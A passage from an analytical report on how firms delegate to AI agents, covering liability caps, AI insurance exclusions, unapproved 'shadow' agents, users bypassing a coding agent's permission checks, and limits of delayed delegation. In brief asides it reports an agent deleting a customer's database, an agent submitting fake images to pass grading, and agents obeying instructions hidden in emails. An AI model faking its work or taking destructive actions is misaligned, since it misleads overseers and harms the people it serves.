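Between companies, the contract often matters more than any of these doctrines. Software suppliers commonly cap what they will pay a customer, for example at the fees from the previous twelve months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits.

Suppose the firm pays a vendor $60,000 a year for the invoice agent, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. A fault that is clearly the vendor's sends $500,000 to the wrong accounts, and the firm can't get it back. The firm can recover at most $60,000 from the vendor, so it bears at least $440,000, or 88% of the loss, although it knows less about how the model works than the vendor or the model's developer. If the vendor rents the model from the developer for $20,000 a year under a similar cap, it can recover at most $20,000 of what it paid the firm, even if the model caused the fault.

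A cap can also make a worthwhile fix unprofitable for the vendor. If the vendor has 1,000 such customers and one in a hundred suffers this loss each year, the customers lose $5 million a year in total, of which the vendor pays $600,000. A permanent fix that cost $1 million a year to maintain would save far more than it cost, but the vendor would lose $400,000 a year by paying for it. It might still do so to avoid losing customers.

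Vendors have good reason to cap their liability. A bad update could hit all 1,000 customers in the same week and cost them $500 million in total, while the vendor earns $60 million a year from them. Without a cap, the vendor would have to charge much more or limit what the agent could do. A compromise would be a higher cap for failures that only the vendor can prevent, such as an update that disables the check on bank details.

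Liability caps don't bind people who never agreed to them. Mobley had no contract with Workday that could limit his claim. A car rental business that lost bookings when an agent deleted PocketOS's database would have had a contract with PocketOS but probably not with the agent's developer, and might struggle to bring any claim against the developer.

### What insurance covers

A firm that can't pass a loss to its vendor may hope to pass it to an insurer. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered a loss caused by AI if they would have covered the same loss from another cause. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts the standard forms that many US insurers use, introduced three optional AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance. This basic business policy pays when a business injures someone, damages property, or commits certain other wrongs, such as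 libel.

Carrier Management, a trade publication, summarizes the forms. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," which includes libel, arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under separate coverage for a firm's products and completed work. Lyons (2026) reports in *Arising Out of AI?* that CG 40 47 defines generative AI to include any trained model that can produce text, images, audio, video, or code. That definition clearly covers an agent built on a language model.

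| What the firm's AI agent does | Coverage that might normally respond | Effect of the ISO forms, if the policy includes them |
|---|---|---|
| Emails other companies that an honest supplier is a fraud | General liability | CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 removes it |
| Sends a delivery driver to an unsafe loading bay, where he is hurt | General liability | CG 40 47 removes it |
| Writes faulty instructions for a heater the firm sells, and a customer is burned | Products and completed operations | CG 35 08 removes it |
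| Pays a thief | Crime or cyber insurance | None |
| Agrees to a bad contract | Often none | None |

The forms barely change coverage for the invoice agent's most likely mistakes, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover a firm's own misdirected payments. They matter more for agents that write to the public or control physical equipment.

Nobody seems to know how many policies contain AI exclusions. After ISO publishes a form, an insurer files it with state regulators and then has to attach it to a particular customer's policy. Carrier Management quotes Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, who had seen more and more filings and expected rapid adoption of some kind of AI exclusion. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the forms but didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Insurers sometimes file forms just to have the option of using them, and an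 insurer that excludes too much may lose customers to one that excludes less.

Berkley, another insurer, went further in 2025 with what it calls an absolute exclusion. Carrier Management reports that it excludes claims involving any use or development of AI, and that it applies to insurance for company directors, professional errors and benefit plan managers. A director sued by shareholders for approving an unreliable payment agent could have no cover. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, from Fenwick, a law firm that advises policyholders, finds similar wording from several insurers, also in policies for employment claims. Fenwick warns that each policy may exclude a different part of the same event, so a company with four policies could still have a gap.

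Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers are generally clarifying how existing coverage applies instead of adding exclusions, and that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording. But a cyber policy usually pays after a security event, such as a break-in, and an agent that uses its own valid login to make an expensive mistake may not cause one. Some insurers may decide that such a loss isn't a cyber loss, which could leave the invoice agent's simplest error, paying the wrong company with nobody attacking, outside both kinds of policy.

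Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell coverage for specific AI risks, such as a model that performs worse than promised or produces false information. Fenwick describes these products as early and not yet widely adopted. Insurers have little claims history for setting prices, and Li adds that agents behave unpredictably and leave sparse audit trails. A firm that could show an insurer two years of complete records might get a lower premium, which would give it a financial reason to keep them.

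### When liability helps and when it backfires

Liability can make a firm more careful. Suppose one in 200 requests to change a supplier's bank details is forged, each forgery costs $12,000, and a phone call that would expose it costs $15. If the firm bears the whole loss, each unchecked request costs it $60 on average, so it calls. If it could shift 90% of the loss to suppliers, an unchecked request would cost it only $6, and it wouldn't call. Hinojosa uses similar reasoning to answer the objection that liability discourages innovation, since a chatbot that is profitable only because customers pay for its mistakes isn't worth protecting.

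The objection is stronger when a loss is rare, enormous and uninsurable. Suppose an agent saves a firm $100,000 a year but has a 1-in-500 chance each year of causing $20 million in harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $40,000 a year, so using the agent is worthwhile. A family business worth $5 million might still refuse, because it would be risking everything for a modest saving. If an insurer offered full coverage for $60,000 a year, the business could use the agent and still save $40,000. An insurance exclusion can therefore prevent useful delegation even when everyone agrees on the odds.

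Owners who are willing to gamble would weigh the same numbers differently. A firm worth $5 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $10,000 rather than $40,000. For a start-up with $50,000 in the bank, the expected loss would be just $100. Suppose the $5 million firm could halve the chance of disaster by spending $15,000 a year on better monitoring. That would prevent $20,000 of expected harm but save the firm only $5,000, so the firm would lose money by doing it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell.

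Liability therefore tends to restrain the firms that have the most to lose, which may also be the ones best able to supervise an agent. Requiring a firm to carry insurance before its agents do dangerous work would help with both problems, if insurers would sell it and charged careless firms more. For the invoice agent, a payment limit is probably simpler, since it caps the possible loss at an amount the firm can pay.

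### The person who clicked approve

The law usually makes companies pay, but blame inside a company can fall on an employee. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, attention centered more on the errors of the operators or pilots than on the design of their systems.

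The backup driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 may be a more recent example of a person blamed for an automated system's failure. Prosecutors charged her and not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Her own conduct complicates the example, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had designed her job, which was to watch a machine that rarely failed, and people who do that tend to stop paying attention, as the testers of Anthropic's coding agent seem to have done.

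The finance manager with 400 payments a day is in a similar position. If 1% of them are wrong and she catches 13.6% of those, she approves about 3.5 bad payments a day under her own name, or roughly 800 in a working year. Outsiders will normally claim against her employer, as Moffatt did, but the employer may still discipline her for approving a bad payment that she had nine seconds to read.

A manager who expects this will be reluctant to sign. She may send back anything slightly unusual, which protects her but delays honest suppliers, or insist on a second signature so that someone else shares the blame. If she expects blame whatever she does, she may just approve requests faster. None of these reactions does much to catch forged bank details.

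A firm might keep an employee approving an AI agent's payments long after learning that she catches few errors, because her approvals can help it defend against lawsuits. If a supplier sues for negligence, the firm can point to a named person who approved each payment as evidence that it took care. That defense would weaken considerably if the supplier's lawyer obtained the approval log and showed how little time she spent on each payment, but many disputes never get that far.

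It would be fairer to judge the manager on what she can control, such as the share of planted errors she catches when she has enough time to look. Whoever set the length of her queue would be responsible for the rest. US law already gives officials similar protection for vouchers left out of an approved sample, and a company's payment policy could protect its managers the same way.

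## Unapproved and loosely supervised use of agents

When a manager protects herself by sending back every slightly unusual payment, her clerks must wait or find another way to finish the work. They may have easy access to an AI agent that the firm never approved, or to an approved one with its checks switched off. Surveys suggest that employees use unapproved AI a great deal, but most don't show whether organizational barriers are the reason.

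### Six routes around a barrier

Suppose the firm won't let its invoice agent handle foreign suppliers until a security review ends next month, but a clerk has 60 invoices from those suppliers to enter by Friday.

| Route | What the clerk might do | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account or device | Photographs the invoices, gives them to a chatbot on her phone and types in the results | A conversation in her private account. The ledger shows only her entries |
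| Self-installed agent | Installs an agent on her work laptop and lets it use her login | Settings files and other traces on the laptop. The ledger shows her name |
| Approved tool with checks off | Sets the firm's own agent to act without asking | A log of the agent's actions, with no human approvals in it |
| Agent feature in software already bought | Turns on an agent that the supplier has added to the email program | The supplier's logs, if the firm can get them |
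| Contractor | Sends the pile to an outside bookkeeper who uses an agent | A contract, a bill and the finished work |
| Advice followed unread | Asks an approved agent how to record each invoice and enters whatever it suggests | An ordinary record of a human decision |

An approved agent running with its checks turned off leaves the best record, because the firm can still list everything it did. When a clerk enters an agent's suggestions without reading them, the record looks just like careful human work, so monitoring software has nothing to flag. She may benefit from doing this even when it harms her employer, and the practice seems common. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that, in a survey across 47 countries, 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI.

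Employees who install their own agents may leave more traces than they realize. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) notes that many agents keep settings files in the user's profile, which remain when the agent isn't running. An expense claim may be the only trace a firm can find of a chatbot used on a private phone. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) recommends searching those claims for unbudgeted AI subscriptions, and checking network traffic, browser data and sign-on logs. Searching expense claims would miss many of the people who pay for AI tools themselves, as 55% of professionals in a LexisNexis survey do.

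Firms can easily overlook agent features added to software they already own, because the security team reviewed the product before the features existed. An employee who turns one on may reasonably think the firm has approved it. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water systems. *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, the resulting paper, lists these features as one of three main ways that shadow AI weakens security.

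Work that goes to contractors is even harder to trace. The GSA clause, for instance, doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. The main surveys of unapproved AI cover employees, so they don't show how much work reaches agents through contractors.

### Checks that users switch off

Evidence that people use approved tools with checks turned off comes from settings files as well as surveys. Users of Anthropic's coding agent can write a standing permission that lets it run certain commands without asking. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

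Most of these rules are very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers the second kind essentially the same as the first, since a Python program can delete files or send data almost anywhere. If these are shares of all active users, as they seem to be, nearly everyone who wrote a standing permission gave the agent almost unlimited freedom, though some of them probably thought they were allowing much less.

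Anthropic also found that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

These figures don't measure rule-breaking. Anthropic offers the settings, many users have no employer whose rules they could break, and bypassing checks can be sensible in an isolated test environment where the agent can't damage anything important. The figures also cover only one product. Switching off its permission prompts may reduce safety only slightly, because testers who saw them stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A finance department whose reviewers catch 80% of bad payments would lose much more protection if it removed their review.

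One customer's experience does look like displacement. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check because permission fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass checks entirely. The check has since blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, though not every blocked action would have done harm. This is one company's account in its supplier's announcement, but the mechanism is plausible.

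An employer can close this route more easily than the others. Administrators can choose the setting for the whole organization, as Garner Health did when it made the automated check the default for all 550 employees, but they can't do this for an agent on a clerk's own phone.

### How many employees use unapproved AI

Estimates range from 27% of employees in 1Password's *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025) to 78% in a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn that Canale and Soulis cite. The other estimates are "up to one third" in Lenovo's *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled*, 44% in the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 52% in Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) and 66% in PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026).

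| Survey | Who answered, and when | What counted | Share | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | Employees, from a sample of 5,200 desk workers in six countries, published October 2025 | Having used AI applications the company hadn't bought or approved | 27% | Access management |
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees of organizations with at least 1,000 workers, December 2025 to January 2026 | Using AI beyond the IT department's oversight | Up to a third | Managed computers and security |
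| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Workers in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | Using AI in ways that break the employer's policies | 44% | Consulting (KPMG) |
| Okta | 492 knowledge workers who had used AI in the past three months, March 2026 | Ever having used an AI tool for work without explicit approval | 52% | Identity management |
| PagerDuty | Office workers outside IT who had used AI for work, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, April 2026 | Having used AI while believing that company policy forbade it | 66% | Software for IT operations |
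| Microsoft and LinkedIn | AI users in a sample of 31,000 people, 2024 | Bringing their own AI tools to work | 78% | AI software |

Much of the range comes from whether a survey reports a share of all employees or only of those who use AI. Okta, PagerDuty and Microsoft counted only people who already used AI. If 60 of a firm's 100 employees use AI and 40 of those 60 have used an unapproved tool, the share is 67% of AI users but 40% of all employees.

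The results also depend on the exact question asked. In Okta's survey, 52% of respondents had used AI without approval at least once, but only 24% did so regularly. Okta asked about *explicit* approval, so an employee whose firm has no approval process might also have answered yes. Microsoft measured whether people brought their own tools to work, which isn't necessarily against any rule.

Wording can't explain everything, because PagerDuty counted only people who believed they were breaking the rules, a stricter test than Okta's, and still got a higher figure. All of its respondents worked at large companies, which may have more rules to break. Some respondents may also have answered carelessly. Among those who had used forbidden AI, 48% said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. That would be nearly a third of all respondents who had used AI for work,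 which seems high for something that people supposedly do in secret.

Lenovo's headline figure of 70% is roughly the share of employees who use AI every week, with or without approval. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* puts the share who use it without oversight at between a fifth and a third. The ends of that range are close to the shares of AI users whose employers provided no AI tools (22%) and no AI training (31%). Lenovo's announcement doesn't explain the range, but if it came from those answers, it would measure the lack of employer-provided tools and training more than employees' unsupervised use of AI.

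The University of Melbourne and KPMG ran the largest of these studies. They surveyed about 48,000 people, including more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. The national samples were representative of adults by age, gender and region, so the study is a better guide to ordinary workers than surveys of large companies or heavy AI users. But its 44% figure covers all breaches of policy. These include uploading sensitive information to public tools, according to TechInformed, and an employee can also break a policy while using an approved tool. Only 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, and an employee who uses a free chatbot where no policy exists isn't bypassing a barrier.

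Some of the results from smaller samples are fragile, as country comparisons show. Okta reports that 67% of American workers used unapproved AI, compared with 31% of French workers. In 1Password (2025), the company's announcement of its own survey, the share was 25% in the United States and 27% in France. A real twofold difference should have appeared in both surveys. Okta probably had only about 50 French workers in its sample, so its French figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

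None of these headline figures measures AI agents separately. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed senior managers at Australian infrastructure operators and heard about widespread use of public chatbots, but found no evidence of unapproved agents. However, senior managers are not in the best position to notice an agent on an employee's laptop, and the interviews ended in April 2026.

### Finding agents that nobody approved

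Surveys depend on what employees will admit, so a firm may prefer to look for agents directly. This is harder than detecting chatbot use, because an employee who visits a chatbot's website leaves a recognizable address in the network logs, while an agent may reach its model through a content delivery network that also carries unrelated traffic.

Suspicious behavior isn't enough to identify an agent, because many ordinary programming tools also keep a connection to a remote service and run commands on the computer. Canale and Soulis describe "behavioral twins", pairs of programs that run the same script with the same pattern of connections, except that one contacts an AI model and the other contacts, for example, a library of software packages. A rule that considers only commands and connection patterns can't distinguish between them.

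They built a Windows program, Agent Detector, that also checks which service a program contacts, what AI software is on the computer, and what its settings files contain. They tested it on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, three of which behaved like the agents. Two simple rules based on behavior flagged all three, while Agent Detector flagged none of the nine. With ordinary user rights, it found every agent in at least three of five runs.

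Those conditions favored the detector, because each scan came seconds after an agent started and most of the agents stayed active throughout. In a separate test, Canale and Soulis scanned an agent that connected only now and then, and found it in 15 of 40 scans. If a clerk's agent behaved like this and worked for ten minutes a day, an hourly scan would have a one-in-six chance of landing in those ten minutes. At the same 15-in-40 detection rate, the detector would have about a 6% chance of finding the agent on a given day and about 72% over 20 working days. Hourly scans would be good enough for an occasional inventory but far too slow to stop a bad payment.

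The detector completely missed an agent that had finished its five-second run before the scan, one inside a Linux environment on the same computer, and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. It does not cover private phones or agents that run entirely in a supplier's cloud. It is best suited to well-meaning employees who aren't hiding anything, whom Canale and Soulis consider the largest group. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge but does not block anything.

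Unapproved agents may also multiply faster than unapproved chatbots, because they can create new tools. An agent might write a script that downloads invoices every night, and the script might call an AI model itself. Canale and Soulis model the number of unapproved tools, X, from one month to the next:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ)X(t) + ρA(t)

Here δ is the share of tools that disappear each month because the firm removes them or people abandon them, and φ is the share of tools that are themselves agents, each of which creates σ new tools a month. A is the number of employees with unapproved agents, who each create ρ tools a month. The total number of tools levels off if σφ is less than δ and grows exponentially if σφ is greater.

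In Canale and Soulis's illustration, every employee eventually creates half a tool a month, and existing tools add another 10% to the total each month. If 15% of tools disappear each month, the total levels off at ten per employee. If only 5% disappear, it grows by more than 5% a month without limit. Real growth would slow once employees ran out of useful things to automate. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, but the model still gives a firm a reason to look for these tools, since it can't deliberately remove a tool it hasn't found.

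### Displacement or coexistence

Unapproved use of AI agents is displacement only if a barrier caused it. If the clerk would have used her own agent even with a quick and capable approved one available, approved and unapproved use merely coexist, and removing the barrier wouldn't make her switch.

Some employees blame organizational barriers for their use of unapproved AI. Among Okta's respondents who used it, 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult, and 49% said the approved tools didn't meet their needs. In PagerDuty's survey, 44% had used AI to work around the limits of approved tools. But larger shares of the Okta group gave reasons that a faster approval process might not change. 80% found it easier to use their own accounts, and 78% said their team already used the tool and considered it normal. These answers don't show how many would have waited for a faster process,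 because respondents could give several reasons and slow approval is a convenient excuse.

Habit probably explains a good part of unapproved use. Among PagerDuty's respondents who used AI for work, 89% had first used an AI tool in their personal lives before bringing it to the office. At the Australian operators, staff used unapproved AI before their employers offered approved tools and continued afterwards, which suggests that the lack of approved tools wasn't the only cause. The approved tools may still have reduced the practice, but the interviews don't measure by how much.

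In *Shadow AI in government*, Butler (2026) partly blames long procurement cycles for unapproved use, yet 27% of government professionals report using unapproved tools, compared with 34% of professionals generally. Slow procurement could still increase unapproved use within government, where the rate could be lower because officials do different work and may be more afraid of breaking rules. But the comparison does not support the idea that the organizations slowest to buy tools have the most unapproved use.

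Rates of unapproved AI use are hard to compare between strict and lenient employers, because stricter rules produce more violations even if employees don't change what they do. An employer that allows every AI tool can't have any unapproved use. Stricter rules may partly explain why 72% of AI users at the larger companies in PagerDuty's survey had broken the rules, compared with 60% at the smaller ones. Employers also impose bans in response to problems, as Samsung did in 2023 when it banned generative AI for its staff after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. If a study found more leaks at companies with bans, the leaks might therefore have led to the bans.

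There is little evidence on whether bans work. Only one of the 27 Australian operators reported no shadow AI, and its representative credited early and comprehensive blocking of unapproved tools. The blocking may have worked, or it may have moved the use to private phones, where nobody saw it. Butler argues that bans tend to push AI use out of view, and Canale and Soulis think blocking without visibility does the same, but neither source gives measurements. Canale and Soulis also cite a model in which prohibition leaves nearly as much risk as before, but this result depends on the model's assumptions.

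Research on unapproved software goes back much further. Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 studies, which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much of it their companies use. They also cite a study of what happened to 27 unapproved systems after they were discovered. Companies phased out some, replaced others, and kept the rest, managed by the IT department or a business unit. A company that discovers a useful unapproved agent could therefore approve it instead of banning it. This research doesn't show how many unapproved systems a stricter rule creates.

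Good causal evidence seems to be missing. None of these surveys or interviews measured the same employees' use before and after a ban or the arrival of an approved tool. A large firm could produce such evidence fairly cheaply by giving the approved agent to a random half of its departments six months before the rest and scanning everyone's laptops throughout. If the share of employees with unapproved agents fell from 20% to 12% in the first group and stayed at 20% in the second, displacement would account for about eight percentage points and coexistence for the other 12. The scans would miss private phones, so the firm should also survey employees anonymously.

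### When a barrier reduces harm

A barrier can reduce total harm even if it pushes some work into a more dangerous channel. Suppose that without it, employees would give an approved agent 100 tasks, each with an expected harm of 1. The unit could be $100 of expected losses. A new approval rule leaves 60 tasks with the agent and cuts the harm of each by 0.3, so together they cause 42. It stops 25 tasks, and employees divert the other 15 to an unapproved agent. If each diverted task carries harm *h*, the total is:

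42 + 15*h*

This is less than the original 100 only if *h* is below about 3.9. The break-even point depends heavily on how employees respond.

| Tasks stopped | Tasks diverted | Harm at which the barrier stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5 | 11.6 per diverted task |
| 25 | 15 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.9 |

If approval becomes a formality and doesn't reduce harm at all, the barrier helps only by stopping work, and the break-even point in the middle row falls to 2.7.

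A barrier looks worse than it is when unapproved use that would have happened anyway is counted as displacement. Suppose employees would have given ten of the 15 diverted tasks to an unapproved agent even without the barrier. The harm without the barrier is then 90 + 10*h*, and the barrier reduces total harm as long as *h* is below 9.6.

These calculations leave out the value of the lost work, and including it can reverse the result. If nobody does the 25 stopped tasks and each was worth 1 to the firm before counting harm, the break-even point falls from 3.9 to 2.2. If each was worth 2, it falls to about 0.5, so the barrier would be worthwhile only if unapproved agents were safer than approved ones. If employees do the stopped tasks by hand, the loss is smaller because the firm loses only their extra time.

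The best-known data on harm come from IBM's annual studies of data breaches. The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that 20% of the organizations studied had suffered a breach involving shadow AI. Breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organizations with a lot of shadow AI than at those with little or none. Emerging Europe reports that in the 2026 study, shadow AI was involved in 43% of incidents, and the average cost of such breaches rose from $4.63 million to $5.39 million.

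The average breach of any kind cost $4.99 million in 2026. If 43% of those breaches involved shadow AI, the others cost about $4.7 million on average, so shadow AI breaches cost about 15% more. That figure can't be compared directly with the break-even factor of 3.9, because IBM measured cost per breach and *h* is harm per task. With 15% higher costs, tasks in the unapproved channel would also have to cause breaches about 3.4 times as often as approved ones to reach the break-even point. Nobody seems to have measured how often they do, because that would require counting the tasks that employees give to unapproved tools.

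IBM's figures also don't show that shadow AI caused the extra cost. An organization that doesn't know which AI its employees use may have other security weaknesses. The sample of organizations wasn't random, and the researchers estimated costs without using financial records. IBM paid for the study and sells security products. The 20% and 43% figures come from two different groups of organizations, and some of the increase may reflect wider use of AI. The figures also omit ordinary agent errors that involve no breach, such as paying the wrong supplier.

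The harm of a diverted task probably varies widely by route. For an approved agent with its prompts switched off, *h* may be close to 1, since the task is about as risky as it was before the firm added the approval rule. For an agent on a clerk's laptop, *h* depends partly on how long mistakes go unnoticed. Suppose both agents make the same error in every payment to one supplier. If the firm notices the approved agent's error after one working day and the unapproved agent's after five, the unapproved agent does five times as much damage, above the break-even point of 3.9.

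The firm could shorten that delay without removing the barrier, for example by letting employees report their own agents without punishment. Only 39% of PagerDuty's respondents would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk a refusal. So many of the others might report their agents if the firm decided quickly which ones they could keep.

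## Whether slower delegation improves oversight

Most firms let AI agents do little on their own. People who favor caution say this gives everyone time to build oversight, but the benefit depends on what firms do with that time and on whether the dangerous activity is actually delayed.

### How much authority organizations grant

Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Fortune* on a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services. Only 6% fully trusted AI agents to run core business processes. Another 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised uses or work outside the core business. Workato and Amazon Web Services, which sell automation and cloud services, sponsored the survey.

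Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organizations' AI programs, for a report published in January 2026. Only 21% said they had a mature governance model for agents, which would include clear rules on which decisions need a person, real-time monitoring and full audit trails. But 74% expected to use agents at least moderately by 2027. So more than half expected at least moderate use but didn't yet have mature governance, even if the 74% includes everyone who did. The leaders were rating their own organizations, and Deloitte sells advice on governance.

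Executives may not know what their agents do, so the engineers who build them are a better source. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents in production or pilot use. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the order of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment. The researchers found many participants through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as estimates for all agents.

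### Rules or unreliable agents

Rules limit an agent's authority, and a sensible firm also limits it to what the agent can handle reliably. For any particular task, the lower limit determines what the agent does, and relaxing the other changes nothing. A firm that abolishes its approval rule, for example, will still restrict an unreliable agent.

When asked for the top challenge in developing agents, 38% of the engineers named core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% named compliance and 3% governance. Errors that accumulate over many steps help explain the short runs. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake spoils the task, it finishes ten steps correctly about 90% of the time and fifty steps about 60% of the time.

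But Pan and colleagues studied agents that had reached users, so their sample wouldn't have included teams whose agent a compliance department had blocked altogether. Even among the 20 teams whose agents reached users, five said that connecting to older systems with existing security and compliance requirements had limited what their agent did or where they could use it.

Executives give a different answer. In the Harvard survey, 31% named cybersecurity and privacy as a main challenge, while 23% named the quality of output. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) quotes a report on 500 companies by Infosys and HfS Research: "containment, not capability, is the current ceiling." Almost 60% of those companies said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks. Engineers and executives may each be describing the problem they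 are responsible for solving. The categories also overlap, because an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's email is both a security risk and unreliable.

The Remote Labor Index tests the reliability of AI agents outside an organization. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, together worth $144,000, according to The Decoder, and people judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The projects include 3D models, videos and data analysis, and take a professional a median of 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report on the index by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The agent works alone, with no manager, purchasing officer or statute restricting it, so organizational barriers can't explain its failures.

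The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a top score of 15.8% by mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. Even at that rate, a firm that sent the agent's work straight to clients would disappoint them more than half the time. For work like this, unreliability is enough to explain why firms keep a person involved.

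The score may even overstate the agent's ability. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't imply that AI could take over a whole profession. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization, and none met its standard for an employee. But matching an invoice to an order is much easier than producing an animated video. Rules are more likely to be the tighter limit for routine office work, where agents already do well.

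The Harvard survey and the study of production agents both date from 2025, when the best agent could complete about one freelance project in forty. Leaders who restricted agents then may have judged them correctly. Repeating the same surveys now would help show what limited delegation most. It was probably unreliability if firms had granted much more authority as agents improved, and probably rules or habits if they had granted little more.

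### Three conditions for delay to help

Delay improves oversight if organizations actually postpone the risky activity, someone learns something useful in the meantime, and that lesson changes how people supervise agents before the agents get more authority. A barrier that doesn't meet all three conditions may still prevent some harm while it lasts, but it doesn't make anyone better prepared for its removal.

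Employees can undermine a delay in delegation by using AI without approval (shadow AI), though a barrier may still reduce total harm if unapproved use isn't too much worse than approved use. Requiring approval for each action can also fail to delay delegation, but less noticeably. If a manager accepts nearly every payment after nine seconds, the agent already has the real authority that the rule was supposed to withhold. A $500 limit in the payment software delays delegation more effectively, because the agent can't send a larger payment however tired the manager is.

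Governments sometimes delay oversight requirements while allowing the activity to go ahead. The EU delayed the AI Act's logging and human oversight duties, but firms can use high-risk systems in the meantime. The delay may lead to better standards, but it also gives firms a reason to start using systems before the duties begin, because many systems already in use by then will be exempt.

### What people can learn while they wait

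The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had sensible ways of learning from restricted agents. Many gave an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less damage and experts are close by. One team's agent investigated computer failures and wrote reports for engineers, but couldn't change the live system. Some teams had a second model score each answer, then had experts check the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without that sample, a firm would rarely discover mistakes in high-scoring answers.

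Other habits made learning harder. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers, and 26% of those surveyed said they had no meaningful baseline for their agent. Feedback can also be slow, as with the insurance-approval team, which may learn of a mistake only when a patient's treatment is late or somebody loses money.

Organizations learn very little by simply waiting. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Another year of the same tests would probably have produced the same reassuring results.

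Reviewers learn more from restricted use, but mostly about common errors. If a reviewer checks *n* payments and finds no error of a certain kind, she can be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than about 3/*n* of payments. The table shows how long the invoice agent would have to run without such an error to give her that confidence, assuming that its errors are independent and she would notice one.

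| To show that an error is rarer than | Payments to check | At 100 checks a day | At 2,000 checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days | Under a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 working days | 2 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12 years | 7 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 120 years | 6 years |

A month of careful checking can justify raising an AI agent's payment limit for ordinary bills. But no realistic delay would give a firm enough experience to show that the agent will never make a one-in-a-million mistake that ruins the firm, particularly if the supplier replaces the model every few months. For those mistakes, the firm needs a safeguard that works even if the agent fails, such as a cap on daily payments.

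Automated checking would speed this up if it were accurate. The Center for AI Safety tried using AI to grade the freelance projects, and 新智元 reports that the automated graders overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold. In one 3D modeling project, the agent submitted fake images of its model, and a grader could detect the fakery only by opening the model itself.

### Whether lessons arrive in time

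Incidents change practice, sometimes quickly. After PocketOS lost its database, Railway closed the gap responsible within a week. Another customer had suffered a less publicized loss eleven days earlier, but Railway hadn't fixed the gap in time to protect PocketOS.

In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices briefly collapsed, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. This is evidence that institutions adapt, but not that delaying delegation improves oversight, because the programs already had the authority to trade and regulators learned from the damage.

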